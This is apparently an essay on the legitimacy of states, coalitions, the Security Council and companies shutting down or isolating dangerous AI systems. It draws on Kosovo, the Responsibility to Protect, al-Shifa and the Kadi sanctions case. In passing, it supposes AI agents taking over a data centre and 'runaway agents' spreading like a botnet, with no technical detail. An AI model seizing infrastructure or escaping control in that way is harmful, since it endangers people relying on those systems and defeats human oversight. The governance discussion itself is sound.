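Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, describes two kinds of legitimacy, one based on participation (government by the people) and the other on results (government for the people). Decisions with effects abroad can lack the first kind entirely. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for them. When State A shuts down a model worldwide, its voters are in the Germans' position, and clinics in other countries that use the model are in the position of the French. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third kind, which depends on how open and accountable the process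 is between the vote and the result.

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) deals with soldiers entering a state to protect its people. It sets six criteria:

- just cause, meaning large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that is happening or likely;
- right intention, meaning that the main purpose is to stop suffering;
- last resort;
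- proportional means;
- reasonable prospects of success;
- right authority, preferably the Security Council's.

A few deaths in C's hospitals would not meet the first criterion. A much deadlier attack might, even with no human attacker, because the commission included natural and environmental catastrophes that a state is unwilling or unable to handle. But *Session 5 Responsibility to Protect*, a course reader, notes that UN members adopted only part of the proposal in 2005. They confined the principle to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and left decisions about force to the Council. For most AI incidents, the six criteria are therefore moral guidance, and they apply to cyber operations only by analogy.

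### Illegal but legitimate

In March 1999 NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO had no UN Security Council mandate, because Russia would have vetoed one. The following year, an independent commission initiated by the Swedish government found that the intervention was illegal but politically and morally legitimate, according to the United Nations' *Kosovo Commission Briefing* (2000). It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, and justified because diplomacy had run its course, RFE/RL reported.

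The commission was uneasy about this verdict and wanted governments to narrow the gap between law and legitimacy soon. It drew up 11 conditions for humanitarian intervention, including sanctions and embargoes, for the General Assembly to consider in a declaration. The Assembly never adopted such a declaration. The Group of 77, then a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had already rejected the "so-called right" of humanitarian intervention in April 2000.

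They worried that strong states would abuse such a right. In 2008 Russia said it was sending its army into Georgia to stop a genocide, but an inquiry for the European Union later found no evidence of one. Russia made a similar claim about eastern Ukraine in February 2022. If NATO may break the law for a good enough reason, Russia can claim that its own reasons were good enough.

Supporters of the Kosovo verdict can reply that Russia's claims were false and that a sound test would have rejected them. A test can do so only if others can check the facts in time. Journalists, refugees and international monitors had described the violence in Kosovo before the bombing began, and monitors who had spent years in eastern Ukraine had reported no genocide. Outsiders would see far less of an AI incident, because a takeover of a data centre by AI agents would produce no refugees who could describe it.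 A government could falsely accuse a rival of running dangerous agents, and it might take weeks for anyone to disprove the accusation.

If the coalition in the hospital case acts without a legal ground, it should therefore say so rather than invent a right that others could also claim. It could also agree in advance to let an arbitrator judge the operation and to pay for the damage if the ruling goes against it. Governments are reluctant to make such promises, and a state looking for a pretext would be even more reluctant.

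### Six questions

These sources suggest six questions to ask about any intervention:

1. Was the decision lawful? This covers right authority and the consent of states.
2. Did the people affected get a hearing? This is Scharpf's legitimacy from participation.
3. Could anyone challenge the evidence? Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public reasons leads here.
4. Were the deciders free of competing interests? This is a stricter form of right intention.
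5. Was the harm proportionate? The answer depends on the cause, the milder measures available and the chance of success.
6. Can anyone obtain redress? Buchanan and Keohane hold that accountability requires standards, information and the power to impose a cost on those who fail.

Buchanan and Keohane treat their conditions as considerations that add up, with no fixed threshold, so an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. But some failures are hard to outweigh. In their view, an institution that abuses human rights cannot make up for it by gradually freeing trade. Similarly, good consultation would hardly excuse a coalition that knowingly cut off an intensive care ward.

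The table gives a typical answer for each route. No treaty body for AI exists, so the row for that route describes what a well-designed one could achieve.

| Route | Lawful? | Hearing? | Evidence open? | Free of competing interests? | Proportionate? | Redress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state order | Usually, at home | Own citizens, through elections | Partly, if a court can review it | Often not | Varies; may cut off the whole world | For the company; rarely for foreign users |
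| Invitation | Yes, within its terms | The host government | Only if the host insists | Partly | Usually; the host sets limits | If the terms provide it |
| Council mandate | Yes | Mainly 15 states | Weakly; no routine court review | No; five states hold vetoes | Depends on the drafting | Very little |
| Ad hoc coalition | Often disputed | Members and the victim | If members publish it | Rarely | Depends on self-restraint | Little, unless promised |
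| Treaty body (proposed) | Yes, for members | Members | Yes, if designed in | Partly, with voting limits | Yes, if designed in | Yes, if designed in |
| Group of companies | On their own systems, subject to competition law | Rarely | Rarely | No | Usually; easy to reverse | Contract and competition claims |

An order from the home state has the clearest link to an electorate. The US order of June 2026 still did badly on most of the questions, because the government published neither its reasons nor its evidence and foreign customers had no say. A statute that required written findings and allowed an appeal to a court would improve the answers to the third and sixth questions for the company. It would do little for a clinic abroad, which would probably have no right to sue.

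An invitation has the strongest legal basis of the routes, but its legitimacy also depends on who gives it. If B is a dictatorship, its government could ask foreign specialists to remove "runaway agents" from servers that in fact belong to the opposition. Their work would be lawful under international law, but people in B would have no good reason to accept it. The specialists should therefore examine the evidence themselves before they remove anything.

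The Council does badly on evidence and redress because nobody can appeal to a court against its decisions. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty noted that, for this reason, the dispute over whether the Council can exceed its own powers will probably stay theoretical. States outside the Council may speak when a matter specially affects them, but they cannot vote.

A coalition starts with the weakest legal position but can meet many of the other tests of legitimacy through its conduct. It can publish its evidence, give C a vote, limit the operation to three servers and set aside money for claims. These steps give people outside the coalition more reason to accept the operation, though they don't make it lawful if it was unlawful.

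Companies have no public mandate, but their measures are usually mild, and they can restore a suspended account in minutes. They therefore need less justification than a state that wipes a disk.

### Interveners who compete with the target

The people who best understand a dangerous model often work for its developer's rivals. If three developers suspend a start-up's accounts, they may gain its customers within days. If a rival leads an investigation of a company, the rival's engineers may copy the model's weights as evidence and acquire years of the company's research. Donors also have interests, as when they earmark money for their own banks.

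The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty accepted that governments may have mixed motives, and may even need some self-interest to justify the cost and risk to their own voters. To test whether the main purpose was still humanitarian, it looked at whether several states were acting together, whether the people they meant to help supported them, and what neighbouring countries thought. The opinion of C's hospitals would be very good evidence of this kind. The number of states is weaker evidence in AI cases, because ten allies may all want the same foreign competitor to fail.

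Barring states with a conflict of interest from voting would deal with part of the problem. Countries in the OECD's anti-bribery group assess each other under a rule of consensus minus one, according to IPS Journal, so the country under review cannot block the findings. An AI body could also bar the home states of the target's main competitors from voting. Their experts could still give evidence, because without them the body might have nobody who understood the system.

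Stopping interveners from profiting would help even more. A neutral party could hold the copied weights under seal, and the companies taking part could promise not to recruit a suspended rival's customers until a review was over. A state that pressed for action against a foreign model should also have to show that it applies the same threshold to its own developers. That rule would be hard to write precisely, but a government that refused even to discuss it would give the others some reason to doubt its motives.

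### The states that nobody intervenes against

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty acknowledged that its test would probably rule out military action against any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, because such action would risk a major war and so fail the requirement of reasonable prospects. The commission argued that this was no reason to leave everyone else unprotected, and that other kinds of pressure can work on large countries, as in 1999, when Indonesia accepted an international force in East Timor.

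That is a good answer for massacres, because a rescue in one country is worth having even if a rescue in another is impossible. It is weaker for AI, because the exempt states also produce the most capable systems. A regime that could isolate servers in B but never question a laboratory in A would miss much of the danger, and B would see that it was being treated unequally. Buchanan and Keohane doubt the legitimacy of institutions that break their own rules for the well connected. They cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

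Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be dangerous under any voting rule, but the large powers could still accept the milder obligations. They could publish the reasons for their shutdown orders, let foreign experts test their developers' models, and allow foreign victims to sue in their courts. B would then be subject to rules that also burden the large powers.

The same commission observed that permanent members who insist on keeping their vetoes have a weak claim to bypass the Council when another member uses one. It wanted the five to agree not to veto action against a humanitarian crisis unless their own vital interests were at stake. France and Britain have since signed a similar voluntary code for mass atrocities, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In an AI emergency, a permanent member could nearly always say that its vital interests were at stake.

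### People who bear the effects without a voice

Before the Security Council's September meeting on AI, The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that three of the four outside speakers ran AI companies. Two of those companies had been on opposite sides of the July break-in.

IPS Journal complained that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry and that, apart from member states' representatives, the meeting heard from no women, no civil society groups and nobody from the Global South. The Council could have partly corrected this by inviting Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. Altman, one of the executives who spoke, told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

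The criticism is fair, although a briefing is not a decision, and governments from poorer countries did speak. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the same session that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022. But the Council's ambassadors start from the facts their briefers give them. In an emergency, the company that built the agents would probably be among the first to brief them, and the hospitals might not get to speak.

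Making an institution more accountable doesn't help if it is accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An AI fund that reported carefully to the companies and governments that pay for it could have the same problem.

Membership rules can exclude people too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the United States and its allies could develop advanced AI jointly with companies, and that this could be more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or one state. A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. An allied project would answer to more voters than a single company does, but most of the world would still be outside it. A poor country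 that accepted inspections to get chips would be consenting in roughly the way a weak state consents to join the WTO.

For planned rules, Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from domestic law, in which an agency publishes a draft and has to consider comments. An emergency leaves no time for that, so a coalition could appoint someone beforehand whose only job in a crisis is to speak for people the coalition doesn't represent, such as the customers of B's hosting firm. That person could ask for an hour's delay to find out whether a dialysis clinic uses one of the servers.

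### Secret evidence and redress

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The US government said the factory was making an ingredient for nerve gas, and relied heavily on a soil sample its agents had collected in secret. It never released the sample for independent testing, and it opposed a UN investigation. The factory's owner sued, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case because it thought judges should not review such a decision by a president. If a coalition wrongly destroyed a data centre in B, courts might dismiss the owner's lawsuit too.

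Governments have real reasons for secrecy, since the evidence may reveal a spy or a flaw that others could exploit. Buchanan and Keohane would nevertheless presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it. They compare such an institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it, which entitles the buyer to suspect the worst.

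One test of the Security Council's sanctions on individuals is whether the people targeted can see and challenge the evidence against them. In 2001 the Council's sanctions committee ordered states to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom it linked to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets because nobody had told him what the evidence was. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests from people on the committee's list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off unless every committee member disagrees or one of them refers the case to the Council.

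An AI coalition could borrow this arrangement. A few security-cleared experts, including at least one chosen by B, would see the secret evidence and say publicly whether it supported the action. They would have to be in place before a crisis. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty looked for an impartial body to vouch for the facts, and many people suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross refused because it has to stay out of political decisions to work everywhere. If lives depended on acting within the hour, the experts could review the evidence the next day, and the coalition could publish most of it after 90 days.

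Victims with more power behind them tend to get more redress. In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. NATO also killed 16 people at Belgrade's television station. Relatives of some of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declined to hear it because the dead had not been within the attacking states' jurisdiction. A clinic in B that loses its files has even less influence than those families had. It would be much better off if the coalition promised compensation before the operation and let an independent panel decide the claims.

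### The cases for narrower and wider authority

All these hearings and panels take time, and somebody may have to act before they can meet. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this by accepting that an institution can fall short of some standards and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the situation without it is bad enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. If a botnet spread across the internet, two or three governments could easily meet the first two conditions. Emergency powers often fail the third, because the people who hold them are slow to give them up.

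If survival were at stake, almost any measure would be proportionate. But the governments that want to act would usually be the ones estimating the danger. When the estimate comes from one government alone, the argument from survival therefore supports isolating a server much better than it supports bombing a data centre.

A second argument for national orders is that voters can remove a president who shuts down the wrong model, while nobody can vote out the Security Council or the board of an AI agency. This argument is serious, and Buchanan and Keohane concede that each step of delegation weakens the public's control. But elected governments answer only to their own voters. The Straits Times reports that President Trump has called AI risks a "hoax". Americans can reject that view at the next election, but a patient in C has no vote in it. The argument is also weak where the home state is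 China, whose people cannot vote their government out.

Others hold that only a body in which every country has a voice can give every country a reason to obey. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty thought that an overwhelming vote in the General Assembly would make an intervention highly legitimate, even though such a vote is not binding. Scharpf's work suggests a limit to this legitimacy, because people accept being in the minority when they share an identity with the majority and trust it to consider their welfare, and this trust is hard to find even within the European Union. A government that lost a vote on its own data centres by 130 to 1 might feel neither that shared identity nor that trust. Requiring unanimity avoids the problem, but Scharpf notes that the search for consensus can prevent any effective solution.

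Inclusive bodies are therefore better suited to making general rules than to running an operation. The General Assembly could take a year to decide which actions against a hospital's network to prohibit, and a coalition could then apply those limits within an hour.
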